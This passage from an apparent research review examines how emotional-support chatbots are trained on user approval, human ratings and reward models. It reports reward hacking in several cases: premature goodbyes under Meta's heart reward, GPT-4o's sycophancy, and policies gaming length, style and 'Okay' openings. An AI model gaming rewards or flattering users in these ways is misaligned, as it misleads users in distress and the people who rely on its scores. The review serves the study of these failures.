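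Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the gains came without a loss of helpfulness or safety, but their table shows some loss of both. They give the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter. A difference of 0.25 means a rater would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time, which is a modest loss.

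The rise in "bye" is a clear case of reward hacking. People often heart the last message of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The policy learned to say goodbye more often, even though ending a conversation doesn't make it pleasant. The version with the highest weight began closing conversations that users hadn't finished. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye after each message. "Bye" also became more common with a weight of 0.1, but the researchers didn't see the model repeat it in this way.

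Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, a side effect that matters more for emotional support. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The original version offers to listen and asks what is on their mind. The reply with the higher P[Love] score also offers to listen, but ends by saying that tough times are temporary and listing places to get help. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a question is often the most useful reply.

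Chai's continuation label penalises the end of a conversation, and Meta's hearts rewarded premature goodbyes. Neither signal depends on whether the person has finished talking about the problem. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, which might prevent premature goodbyes, but they didn't test this. They also don't say whether Meta released either version beyond the experiment.

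### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

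OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

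Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an invented example of how this can happen, the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.30 above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.12 towards flattery. Any one change leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.18, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.06. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights or a test of each change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

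Some people want agreement for understandable reasons. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions among ChatGPT users and found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirming replies. The researchers searched for posts about sycophancy, so their sample can't show how common this is. But the finding suggests that the users who most need careful support may also give agreeable replies a thumbs up.

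OpenAI's checks before launch failed for different reasons. Its offline tests generally looked good, but the ones it relied on to approve a launch didn't measure sycophancy. In the A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Those tests were based on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so, like the new reward, they could rate a model as better when it was only more flattering. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the positive test results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

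The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The problem was probably noticed so quickly because it affected so many people. A few days of complaints and average ratings might not have exposed a policy that behaved badly with only 2% of users, like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

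OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to trying models early. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. This last change addresses the mistake most directly, provided the company follows it when A/B results favour launching.

In the earlier post, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The change should help with flattery that people soon tire of. It may not help someone who stays satisfied for months with a chatbot that always takes their side, because long-term satisfaction is different from wellbeing.

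### OpenAI's later statements

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It also said that it checks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Chai treated return visits as a sign of engagement. Return visits could reflect usefulness, engagement or dependence.

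When OpenAI updated GPT-5 that October, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. The new test uses language models to check whether replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. This could catch a reply that encourages someone to depend on the chatbot, but it can't show whether people are becoming dependent, which could happen through many replies that each seem harmless.

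Two OpenAI posts concentrate on mental health and acute danger. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and reported that a Californian court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. It reported that safe responses in long simulated conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These tests use long conversations because danger may become clear only over many messages. Neither post discusses emotional reliance or whether ChatGPT is still trained on users' approval.

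Approval can also conflict with safety when a company withdraws a model. Many users reacted emotionally when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o. *Clinical Assessment of Psychological Safety Across GPT Model Generations* compared GPT-4o with later models to test whether these users had lost something. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored as low as 3.6 out of 10 for detecting the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. However, the later models' advice was less safe overall, so users' attachment to GPT-4o wasn't simply a preference for the more dangerous model.

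### Inferring priorities from transcripts

Companies rarely publish the rewards used to train their chatbots, so outsiders can only study how the chatbots behave. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. Users of Character.AI and Replika, which are companion apps, donated their transcripts. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from an experiment in which 110 people talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. The chatbot had minimal instructions and a memory of earlier sessions.

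A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as distress with an outside cause, distress from within, or a request for help. It sorted each reply into one of seven, such as advice, a follow-up question, or agreement with a belief. The researchers then used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The method assumes that a chatbot chooses more valuable types of reply more often:

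$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the category of the user's message, $a$ is the type of reply, and $Q$ is the inferred long-run value of that reply. The sum runs over all seven reply types. If a chatbot answers distress with a question 40% of the time and with advice 20% of the time, $Q$ must be higher for the question than for advice by log 2, or about 0.69.

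When users' distress came from within, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked questions, while Character.AI had no dominant type of response, perhaps because its transcripts include more than a hundred user-made characters. The transcripts came from different users and settings, so the gaps don't reflect only differences between the products.

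GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. Its rate of follow-up questions fell by about 8 percentage points a week when users' distress came from within, and by 6.5 points a week when it had an outside cause. When the distress came from within, the chatbot also increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere. Its growing memory of each user made these changes possible without new training. The study doesn't show whether users fared worse as a result.

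Chu and colleagues also compared groups of users, but treat most of these results as exploratory because some groups were small. GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions about distress with an external cause when users had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and loneliness. Replika asked these users more questions about distress with an internal cause and agreed with their beliefs less often.

An audit like this can show how a released chatbot tends to respond to people in distress and whether that changes over time. A test with single prompts would miss such a change. The audit is less useful for detecting sycophancy, because Gemini found only 31% to 46% of the replies that human annotators had labelled as agreement with a user's belief.

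As Chu and colleagues say, the method can't recover the reward a company used in training. It infers an "effective reward" for the whole product, including its system prompt and safety filters. Replika's many questions could come from a reward for questions, a reward for long conversations, imitation of human conversations or a line in its instructions. If these causes produced the same replies, the inferred values would be the same. As with Bradley-Terry scores, the behaviour determines only the differences between the values.

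On new conversations, the inferred reward predicted replies about as well as smoothed counts of how often each type of reply followed each type of message, although it did better in some rare situations. Adding the chatbot's previous reply, which the audit's model does not use, improved predictions much more.

The fall in GPT-4.1's questions resembles what happened when Meta trained for hearts, but the audit can't show that approval training caused it. Meta could identify the cause because it had versions of one model that differed only in the weight on hearts. Outsiders would need similar versions of GPT-4.1 or Replika to test that explanation.

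## Rewards learned from human ratings of whole conversations

Users can rate single replies with a heart or thumb, but most never do. It is easier to ask for their opinion once the conversation is over. Someone who has just talked for half an hour can usually say whether the conversation left them feeling good. Scoring each of the eighty or so replies they received would be tedious, and stopping to score them during the conversation would ruin it.

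Scores for single turns can also mislead. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot that responds to a request by asking for more details. A rater who sees only that turn can't tell whether the question will lead to a better answer or waste time.

The drawback of rating whole conversations is that it is harder to work out which replies affected the rating, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. The final emotion score in *RLVER* has the same problem, but a simulator can produce thousands of scored conversations, whereas human ratings are scarce.

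### Splitting one rating across the turns

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit Multimodal Feedback*, developed GELI, a method that estimates how much each turn contributed to a conversation's overall rating. They used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations between people about subjects such as family, politics and COVID-19. These were ordinary conversations rather than emotional support, and they lasted 31 minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall.

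GELI's reward model scores every utterance, and its training pushes the scores to add up to the listener's rating:

$$L_{\text{rating}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(R - \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $R$ is the rating, $s_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ is the speaker's next utterance and $r$ is the reward model's score for it. The average runs over conversations. Because the conversations are long, Lee and colleagues score a random sample of turns and scale up the result instead of adding up every turn's score.

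This loss constrains only the total. With enough conversations, a model could learn which kinds of utterance go with high ratings, but the training set had only 500, and their ratings probably didn't differ much. Across the dataset, about 77% of ratings were 70 or above and only 2% were below 50. A reward model trained with this loss alone gave nearly the same score to every turn.

Lee and colleagues therefore added a hand-designed hint. A classifier examines the listener's face after each utterance, and $f_t$ is 1 if the listener looks happy and 0 otherwise. The full loss combines the two signals:

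$$L = \lambda L_{\text{rating}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_t - r(s_t,a_t))^2\big]$$

The reward model itself reads only text, so it can later score a chatbot's replies without a camera.

Suppose Dana talks about her sister on a video call with a friend, who speaks four times. Dana rates the call 3. The rating is small to keep the scale realistic, since a CANDOR rating of about 80 spread over about 80 utterances comes to roughly 1 each. The table compares three ways of splitting the 3, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

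| Friend's turn | Dana's face | Equal split | Lopsided split | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what happened | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.235 |
| Says she had every right to block her sister | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.235 |
| Says one argument may not prove that her sister doesn't care | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.235 |
| Offers to come over | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.235 |
| Total | | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| Rating loss | | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
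| Face loss | | 0.31 | 1.63 | 0.06 |
| Combined loss | | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Dana's rating fits both the equal split and the lopsided one, because both add up to 3, but her facial expressions can be used to choose between them. The best split by that measure gives the friend's agreement about five times as much credit as the friend's disagreement, which would be a mistake if the disagreement was what made the call worthwhile. Using her expressions just after each remark also brings back the dependence on immediate reactions that a whole-conversation rating was supposed to avoid.

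GELI's totals also fit the human ratings only loosely. On held-out conversations, their root-mean-square error was about 13 points, compared with about 16 for always guessing the average rating.

### The same chatbot with different rewards

Lee and colleagues then used PPO to train Llama-2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on GELI's scores and on several simpler rewards. Crowdworkers read excerpts from CANDOR conversations and marked which replies met each of eight criteria. The table gives the percentage of replies that met each criterion, for five of the eight.

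| Reward | Emotional connection | Positive feelings | Would talk to it again | Specific | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-2) | 30.7 | 26.7 | 28.0 | 77.3 | 80.3 |
| Human rating only | 21.3 | 16.3 | 11.3 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| Sentiment rule only | 20.7 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 82.0 | 89.7 |
| Facial-expression rule only | 22.7 | 25.3 | 26.0 | 67.7 | 90.0 |
| GELI (rating and facial expression) | 39.7 | 44.3 | 41.7 | 80.3 | 80.7 |
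| Real speaker's reply | 16.0 | 16.3 | 17.3 | 82.7 | 85.3 |

Training on the human rating alone made the chatbot worse than plain Llama-2 on all eight criteria. In the example Lee and colleagues print, it fills its reply with "like", "um" and "totally". On SODA, synthetic conversations it hadn't trained on, crowdworkers judged that 47% of its replies made sense, compared with 90% of Llama-2's. Yet the chatbot scored slightly higher than Llama-2 on GELI's own reward model (0.507 against 0.493), so a developer relying on that score would have missed the decline.

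GELI came first on six of the eight criteria. Its lead on positive feelings was large, even though scores on that criterion varied by about 12 points between samples. But Lee and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

The real speakers' scores are a reason to doubt the test. Only 17% of their replies made crowdworkers want to talk to them again, although most participants in CANDOR conversations rated them 70 or higher. Spoken replies that work well in a conversation, such as "uh huh, yeah", look poor in a transcript, so the crowdworkers were probably judging how well each reply read rather than how the listener had felt.

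In another of the paper's examples, a user says that he now phones his psychiatrist and that going to the office seemed unnecessary. Llama-2's reply agrees but adds that some things are better in person. The reply from GELI's version only agrees, and twice calls phone appointments "really great". A reward for making listeners feel positive could easily train away mild disagreement, though a single example is weak evidence of this.

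### A language model does the splitting

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025) replaces the facial-expression rule with a language model, in a method named LLM-GELI. OpenAI's o3-mini receives the full transcript and the listener's rating, with instructions to find the utterances that mattered and give each a positive, negative or zero score, so that the scores add up to the rating. A small reward model then learns to predict these scores from the text, and its predictions serve as the rewards for training Llama-2 with PPO.

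A second version also gives o3-mini a written description of the listener's facial expression, gaze, nods and tone of voice, which can change the split. When one speaker asked whether the other had finished college, the text-only version scored the question as neutral or mildly positive. The version with the listener's reactions scored it as clearly negative, perhaps because the question had made the listener uncomfortable.

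On CANDOR, versions of LLM-GELI came first on six of nine criteria. Their lead over GELI was often tiny, such as 26.3% against 26.0% for understanding social situations, and GELI scored higher on emotional connection, positive feelings and wanting to talk again. The gain in basic quality was clearer. GELI had reduced the share of replies that made sense from 94% to 87%, while the share was 95% for the LLM-GELI version with listener reactions.

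The researchers also tested the chatbots on 100 excerpts from ESConv, where people were seeking support.

| Reward | Positive feelings | Would talk to it again | Specific | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-2) | 17.0 | 17.1 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| Human rating only | 14.9 | 12.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| GELI | 29.1 | 31.1 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| LLM-GELI, text only | 35.0 | 31.1 | 75.1 | 83.0 |
| LLM-GELI, with listener's reactions | 36.0 | 39.9 | 76.0 | 77.0 |

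LLM-GELI came first on five of nine criteria: positive feelings, social understanding, interest and two measures of whether people would want to talk to the chatbot again. But its replies were less specific and less sensible than those of untrained Llama-2. Nearly a quarter of the replies from the version with listener reactions didn't make sense to the crowdworkers, compared with 8% for Llama-2. Someone in distress might find a warm but generic reply pleasant and still get little help from it, as happened with the sympathetic agent in Hong and colleagues' small test.

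The LLM-GELI reward comes partly from a person, who rates the whole conversation, and partly from o3-mini, which divides that rating among the turns. Since most CANDOR ratings fall in a narrow range, much of the difference between good and bad turns in the training data probably comes from o3-mini. The researchers don't compare LLM-GELI with a version in which o3-mini scores the turns without any human rating, so it is unclear how much the human ratings contributed. They also warn that small changes to the prompt can change the scores considerably.

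The reported accuracy doesn't settle the question. The researchers say that LLM-GELI's turn scores add up to within about 5 points of the real rating, compared with 13 for GELI. But o3-mini receives the rating along with instructions to match it. The 5-point figure is impressive only if it comes from the small reward model's predictions for conversations whose ratings played no part in its training.

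### Preferences between whole conversations

A rater can also compare two complete conversations and say which went better. Lang and colleagues built an algorithm called multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO) for this kind of feedback. The policy holds two conversations that start from the same situation, and a preference model estimates the probability that a rater would prefer one to the other. MTPO then values each turn by what it leads to:

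$$Q(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{this conversation} \succ \text{another}) - \alpha \sum \text{KL}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is the next reply. The first term is the probability that the finished conversation will beat another that the same policy generated from the beginning. The second is a KL penalty on the remaining turns, with strength $\alpha$. Suppose conversations that continue from a question win 70% of these comparisons, while those that continue from a piece of advice win 45%. If the penalties are equal, training favours the question, although nobody has rated the question itself.

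MTPO differs from the standard method, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give every conversation a fixed score. Fixed scores can't represent circular preferences, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. MTPO doesn't need such scores. It searches for a policy whose conversations raters would prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. Lang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the algorithm, with a KL penalty, converges to such a policy.

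In their main experiment, one language model taught another, which played a student with a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities. For the single-turn baseline, the rater compared two possible replies by their likely effect on the conversation. For the multi-turn version, it compared finished conversations. When both versions used an ordinary reward model, the rater preferred the multi-turn one in 55% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter teacher and 82% with a three-billion-parameter teacher. The better variant of MTPO beat the multi-turn reward model in 71% of comparisons with the smaller teacher and 86% with the larger one.

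The rater was Google's Gemini Ultra, although the paper's title refers to "human feedback". Lang and colleagues say this experiment aimed to match Gemini's preferences, not people's. Gemini also judged the final comparisons, so the high win rates could partly come from replies that exploit its weaknesses. The results still show that judging the finished conversation works better than guessing a reply's effect in advance, at least when the judge stays the same.

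In a second experiment with a more objective goal, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. MTPO, which received only preferences between conversations, scored 58.6, about the same as a policy trained directly on the sale price (58.4). A policy trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model scored 53.2. Comparisons of whole conversations can therefore carry enough information to train on. An emotional-support agent would need many such comparisons from people, who would have to read two long conversations for each one.

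### Echo-N1: preferences that people checked

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a companion chatbot, using one reward for empathy and another for sounding human.

The preference data for empathy started with human-annotated dialogues. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each dialogue, inferred what the user was like, wrote five replies to the last message and graded them from 1 to 5. The dialogue's original annotator then checked the results. Gemini also rewrote replies graded 3 or lower until it had an ideal version, and the training pairs ranked this version above weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because they thought annotators would judge by their own tastes instead of the user's. That concern is fair, but Gemini's grades are also biased, and an annotator who only checks them may not notice.

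Both reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The empathy reward is 1 if one model prefers the policy's reply to a mediocre reply from Gemini, and 0 otherwise. The humanlike reward is 1 if the other model classifies the reply as written by a person.

Zhang and colleagues first tried prompting existing language models to judge whether replies sounded human. The policy's reward kept rising while it wrote strange replies that the judge wrongly rated as human-sounding. The researchers collected these replies as a second, harder test for their own models.

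| Humanlike judge | Accuracy on ordinary test | Accuracy on replies that fooled a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained model that sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained model that also sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The trained models did much better than the prompted language models on the ordinary test. But the correct answers on that test are based on who wrote each reply, so the result is weak evidence about rewards fitted to human ratings. A prompted language model may be poor at recognising machine-written text and still be a reasonable judge of support.

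The reward model that was given only the reply was more accurate on both tests, by almost 60 points on the harder one. Surprisingly, the policy trained with it hacked the reward severely, learning to write replies that sounded natural but didn't make sense in context. In an invented example, "haha same, I'm so done with today" sounds like something a person would write, but it would be a terrible answer to someone whose father has just gone into hospital. A reward model that isn't given the message about the father can't penalise the reply for ignoring it.

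The model that was given the conversation didn't cause this problem. Zhang and colleagues used it for the final chatbot, although it recognised the old tricks less than a third of the time. To stop it from relying on style alone, they had trained it partly on dialogues whose last user message they had replaced with one from another dialogue.

The empathy models show a similar gap between test accuracy and usefulness. One test used preferences from the same annotators as the training data, while the other used replies written by a different language model, Kimi-K2.

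| Empathy judge | Same annotators | Replies from Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| Trained 32B model with written reasoning | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Trained 72B model that outputs only a score | 98.0% | 78.3% |

(The models that write out reasoning had to choose correctly with the two replies in either order, so their figures come from a stricter test than those in the last row.)

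Training on the checked preferences improved Qwen3-32B. It overtook Gemini on familiar data but fell 23 points behind Gemini on Kimi-K2's replies. The Kimi-K2 result may be more relevant to reinforcement learning, where the policy's replies also become less like the training data. However, Gemini had graded the replies for the preference data, so its accuracy may partly reflect agreement with its own grades. Zhang and colleagues rejected Gemini as a reward because it needed prompts thousands of tokens long, which would have made training slow and expensive.

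The reward model that outputs only a score was the most accurate on familiar data but the worst for training the policy. Within a few steps, the policy's replies reached the maximum length. The better replies in the preference data had usually been longer, so the reward model had learned to reward length regardless of content. Scoring each reply against a reference delayed this reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, and replacing the continuous reward with 0 or 1 also delayed it. With the reasoning reward model, the reward rose steadily and the policy didn't degenerate into producing long replies.

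This is good evidence that two reward models fitted to the same preferences can behave very differently, but weaker evidence that written reasoning caused the difference. The reasoning model also had fewer parameters and was paired with the humanlike reward, which probably discouraged rambling. If the other run lacked that reward, this could explain part of the difference.

Echo-N1's final scores come mostly from simulated users and language-model judges. It beat the original Qwen3-32B in 80% of comparisons on a private empathy test, but its score on a test of memory, consistency and common sense fell from 45 to 35. During training, the policy received a finished conversation history and wrote one reply, which Zhang and colleagues call "pseudo multi-turn", so the reward could not reflect how the user responded.

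### Fresh human labels every two weeks

A reward model fitted once to human preferences goes out of date as the policy changes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company addressed this for a general-purpose model with about 500 billion parameters. Every two weeks, annotators compared pairs of replies to 200 to 300 prompts and scored replies on nine attributes, including coverage, focus and tone. The replies came from the latest versions of the model and from comparable models. The company used these labels to recalibrate the reward model and a separate judge used for testing.

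The labels showed that raters' standards for a good reply changed as the chatbot improved. With early versions, their overall preference depended most on whether a reply covered the whole request. Later versions usually did, so staying focused mattered more. A reward model fitted only to the early labels would have kept rewarding coverage and might have led to bloated replies.

Fresh labels didn't prevent reward hacking. With the first version of the training recipe, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. With the second, which used stronger judges and better comparison replies, quality levelled off early. Quality kept rising only with the third, which fixed the exploits the company had found and penalised long answers. Using expert raters doesn't guarantee protection from hacking either, since a policy also hacked a reward model fitted to psychologists'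 preferences.

As a final check, the company compared its automated judge's prediction with human ratings of the finished model. The judge predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2, another open model, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. Many studies of emotional support never make this comparison. The average can be accurate even if the model harms a small group of users, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

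Several details make the method less suitable for emotional support. The training prompts were general-knowledge questions and requests for advice, and Reflection AI cut every conversation to the user's first message. The company also penalised unnecessary follow-up questions and clarifications, a habit the policy had picked up from other tasks. This penalty is sensible when someone wants a fact, but a grader who sees only one message and one reply can't know what a question would have led to, which is the problem Lang and colleagues describe.

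The way the company combined ratings could also cause trouble. Five annotators judged each pair, and the company averaged the ratings of the three who agreed most. This removes careless ratings but also minority views. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the same method could have discarded one of the three psychiatrists' ratings.

### Direct comparisons between sources of reward

Few experiments change only where the reward comes from. The table lists what changes and what stays the same in the comparisons above.

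| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Human rating, sentiment rule, facial-expression rule, or rating plus facial expression | Llama-2, PPO, type of reward model, criteria for judging replies |
| LLM-GELI | Whether a facial-expression rule or o3-mini guides the split | Human ratings, Llama-2, PPO |
| Zhang and colleagues, accuracy tests | Prompted or trained judge | Test replies |
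| Zhang and colleagues, training runs | Reward model with or without written reasoning | Preference data, training settings |
| Lang and colleagues | Preferences between replies or between conversations | Gemini as the rater, the teacher model at the start |

Of these, only Lee and colleagues trained the same chatbot on a human rating and on hand-written rules, an experiment the LLM-GELI study repeated on CANDOR. Training on the human rating alone gave the worst results on most criteria in the original test and on every criterion in the repeat. Jaques and colleagues had similarly weak results with sparse upvotes.

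The experiment compares scarce labels with plentiful ones as much as it compares people with rules, so it doesn't show that rules measure conversations better than people do. The ratings gave the reward model one number for each of 500 conversations, while the rules gave it a label for each of tens of thousands of utterances. GELI's results suggest that the ratings contained useful information, since adding them to the facial-expression rule raised the share of replies that conveyed positive feelings from 25% to 44%.

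Human ratings and LLM judges have not been compared directly as sources of reward. LLM-GELI always includes the human rating, Echo-N1's preferences came from Gemini with human checks, and Lang and colleagues used no human preferences. A fair test would have people seeking support rate their own conversations, have a language model rate the same conversations on the same scale, and train one copy of the same policy on each set of ratings.

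## A reward model learned from psychologists' preferences

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues tested clinical psychologists' preferences as a reward by training a counselling chatbot on a reward model fitted to them, and the chatbot learned to hack the reward model. Such preferences should make a relatively good reward, because psychologists probably know better than crowdworkers or app users which replies help someone in distress. Four of the five researchers work at Sword Health, which develops its own mental-health chatbots.

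The Bradley-Terry reward model learned from about 30,000 samples and picks the reply psychologists preferred in 78.5% of test cases. Some of its errors may arise because the psychologists disagreed with one another, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did.

The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, further fine-tuned for clinical appropriateness. It was trained to write the counsellor's next reply in samples of real conversations, drawn from a private set of 10,000. Training lasted 200 steps, and at each step a variant of GRPO compared 16 replies to each of 32 conversations. In total, the policy wrote about 100,000 replies to 6,400 conversations, so it learned to hack the reward in less than one pass through the data.

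### How MindEval scores a conversation

Baldo and colleagues tested for hacking with MindEval (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the same company. One language model plays a patient, the chatbot being tested plays the clinician, and a third model acts as judge. Each patient's profile includes a life history, a way of talking and a level of depression and anxiety. The judge reads the whole conversation and rates it from 1 to 6 on five axes, using guidelines that clinical psychologists helped to design. Scores of 5 and 6 are meant to be rare. The MindEval score is the average over all five axes and 50 patients.

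Four psychologists rated 60 of these conversations so that the researchers could compare their ratings with the judge's. The table gives an example fault for each axis and two measures of agreement between the judge and the psychologists' average rating. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two raters order the conversations, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. The last column shows how often the judge and the psychologists agreed on which of two chatbots did better with the same patient, where guessing would give about 50%.

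| Axis | Example of a fault | Kendall's tau | Same choice of chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | Validating the patient without direction, which reinforces unhelpful patterns | 0.31 | 58% |
| Ethical and professional conduct | Claiming to have feelings | 0.35 | 71% |
| Assessment and response | Missing the patient's main emotion | 0.23 | 52% |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | Making the patient dependent | 0.17 | 61% |
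| AI-specific communication quality | Repetitive or templated phrases | 0.48 | 73% |
| Average of all five | | 0.38 | 67% |

Overall, the judge agrees with the psychologists about as well as they agree with one another, which Pombal and colleagues call strong agreement. But the psychologists' agreement with one another was low, ranging from 0.12 to 0.39 on Kendall's tau, and the judge's agreement with them is much weaker on some axes than on average. The judge is best at detecting when a chatbot doesn't sound human. It hardly did better than chance at choosing the same chatbot as the psychologists when the question was how well the chatbot understood the patient.

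The score also depends on which model is the judge. GPT-5's conversations averaged 3.60 when judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the standard judge), 4.24 by GPT-5 itself and 3.07 by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pombal adds in *Inside MindEval* that the three judges agreed more with each other than with people. MindEval scores are therefore most useful for comparing chatbots under the same judge.

None of the 12 models in the original test reached an average score of 4. One psychologist complained that the AI "kept patients in their comfort zone" and avoided deeper emotional work. The guidelines penalise this kind of validation, which makes MindEval a better check on supportive chatbots than a test that rewards warmth alone. But the psychologists found that the simulated patients opened up quickly and nearly always accepted suggestions. The benchmark also leaves out emergencies such as imminent self-harm, and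 it can't show whether anyone gets better.

### The reward rose while the MindEval score fell

When Baldo and colleagues trained the policy on the reward model alone, its MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by step 200. The reward kept rising while the score fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. The table compares the best version of the policy with the average of the versions tested between steps 150 and 200.

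| Axis | Peak | Late in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | −0.12 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | −0.15 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | −0.23 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | 3.76 | 3.51 | −0.25 |
| AI-specific communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | −0.77 |
| Average | 3.69 | 3.39 | −0.30 |

About half of the total decline is in AI-specific communication quality, the axis on which the judge agrees best with psychologists. The other four axes fell by 0.19 on average, so the decline isn't only in style, but the evidence for those drops is weaker because the judge agrees less with psychologists on those axes.

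The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The researchers also checked the final policy's replies to 1,000 new conversations against a list of 20 habits, such as stacking several questions or repeating the user's words at length. Over 90% of the replies had at least one, and the average reply had more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start of training.

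In one conversation, a user says they smiled that day because they met their wife after her dental appointment and had ice cream. The policy replies as if the user had described the day the couple first met. It calls this a fond memory, asks what she was like "on that first date", and then asks whether the user would rather talk about their family or something else. This is only one example, but a psychologist would be unlikely to prefer this reply to one that understood the message.

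"Okay" is a good way to start a reply, but it becomes irritating when most replies start with it. The reward model could not detect this repetition because it scored one reply at a time, and the earlier turns came from the dataset rather than the policy. Training then reinforced the opening across many conversations. The researchers don't establish why the reward model favoured it. Perhaps the replies that psychologists preferred tended to acknowledge the user before going on, and "Okay" is an easy way to appear to do that.

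The psychologists' expertise didn't prevent any of this, because their preferences covered only the replies they had seen. One of Echo-N1's reward models had failed in a similar way.

### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, called Dynalize, keeps the reward model and adds penalties for habits that appear to be exploiting it. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent replies, two from each of 16 conversations, along with their scores and whether training would reinforce them. It is instructed to look for flaws in the high-scoring replies and describe each precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in a single reply. It must find the same flaw in at least two conversations, and another check discards penalties that overlap with existing ones. At most one new penalty takes effect at a time. A smaller language model then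 checks every reply against the current list, and a penalty is dropped when none of the sampled replies triggers it.

The reward becomes

$$r' = r - \lambda n$$

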